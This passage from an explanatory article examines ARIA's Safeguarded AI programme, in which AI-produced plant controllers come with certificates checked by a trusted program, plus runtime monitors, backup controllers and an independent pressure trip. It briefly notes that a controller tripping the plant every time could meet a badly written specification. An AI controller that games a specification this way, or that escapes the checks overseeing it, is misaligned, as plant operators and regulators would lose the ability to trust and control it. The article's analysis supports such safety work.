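For a chemical plant, this would work roughly as follows. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the plant and a specification of acceptable behaviour. An AI system then produces a controller and a certificate that the controller meets the specification in that model. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, and the controller may run only if the check succeeds. The barrier function in the temperature example is a simple certificate, and nobody has to trust the program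 that found it either.

The specification can include probabilities. Ammann, the programme's director, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing in the thesis *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026. The comparison matters in a plant because doing nothing ends in a trip in all five of Alhazmi's safety-gap scenarios. A controller that also tripped the plant every time would therefore satisfy a specification that only forbids making trips more likely.

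Ammann gives two reasons for changing the plan. AI progressed faster than ARIA expected, so the agency cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It starts with cybersecurity and is intended to extend to physical systems, with industrial process control listed as a possible application. For such applications, Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. This design is close to the Simplex architecture.

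So far ARIA lists dozens of funded research projects for the programme, mostly on theory, but no results. Ammann's main evidence that verified software can survive real attacks comes from an earlier American military programme, HACMS. Its formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. This is impressive evidence about software security, but it doesn't show that anyone can write an adequate model of a reactor's chemistry. A plant demonstration before ARIA's programme finishes at the end of 2027 would be much better evidence.

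### Can anyone model a whole plant and keep the model current?

The case for quantitative guarantees is that they could replace several weak claims with a single strong one. An AI system could also produce a new certificate whenever the controller or the plant changed, which might be quicker than repeating the simulation trials. Ammann expects AI to reduce the work needed for proofs, which has historically risen steeply with the size of the system. If it does, the work of verification will no longer be a good reason to accept an unverified monitor or shutdown program.

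A regulator could also check a certificate without repeating the developer's work. Ammann points out that the regulator would need good reason to believe that the proof concerns the installed version of the system.

The doubt is whether the model and the specification are correct. AI may be able to write a plant's equations in an afternoon, but someone still has to measure their parameters, including the present condition of hundreds of valves and heat exchangers. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, and part of her programme aims to help people examine them.

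The model must be updated continuously to match the plant. Ammann proposes a monitor that checks whether incoming measurements agree with the model. This works when the plant drifts slowly and the monitor has time to respond. But some changes, such as a partly blocked relief line, show up only during a severe upset and can go unnoticed until then. The monitor can also raise the alarm too often, as it did on the fastest track in the robot study, and operators would soon ignore it.

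Doubt about the model limits a certificate just as doubt about the simulator limited the earlier reliability figures, but a separate trip makes that doubt much less dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certificate limits the demands on the trip to one in a million years, but there is a 2% chance that the model has missed something important and the true rate is one a year. With the yearly tested valve from the earlier example, the expected accident frequency is about

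$$0.02 \times 3.7 \times 10^{-3} \approx 7 \times 10^{-5} \text{ per year}.$$

This meets the target of 10⁻⁴ a year only because of the trip. Without the trip, the same doubt would give an expected 0.02 overpressures a year, 200 times the target. For the top claim to hold, the trip has to work even when the model behind the certificate is wrong, so the owner should choose the trip's pressure setting and test its valves without relying on that model.
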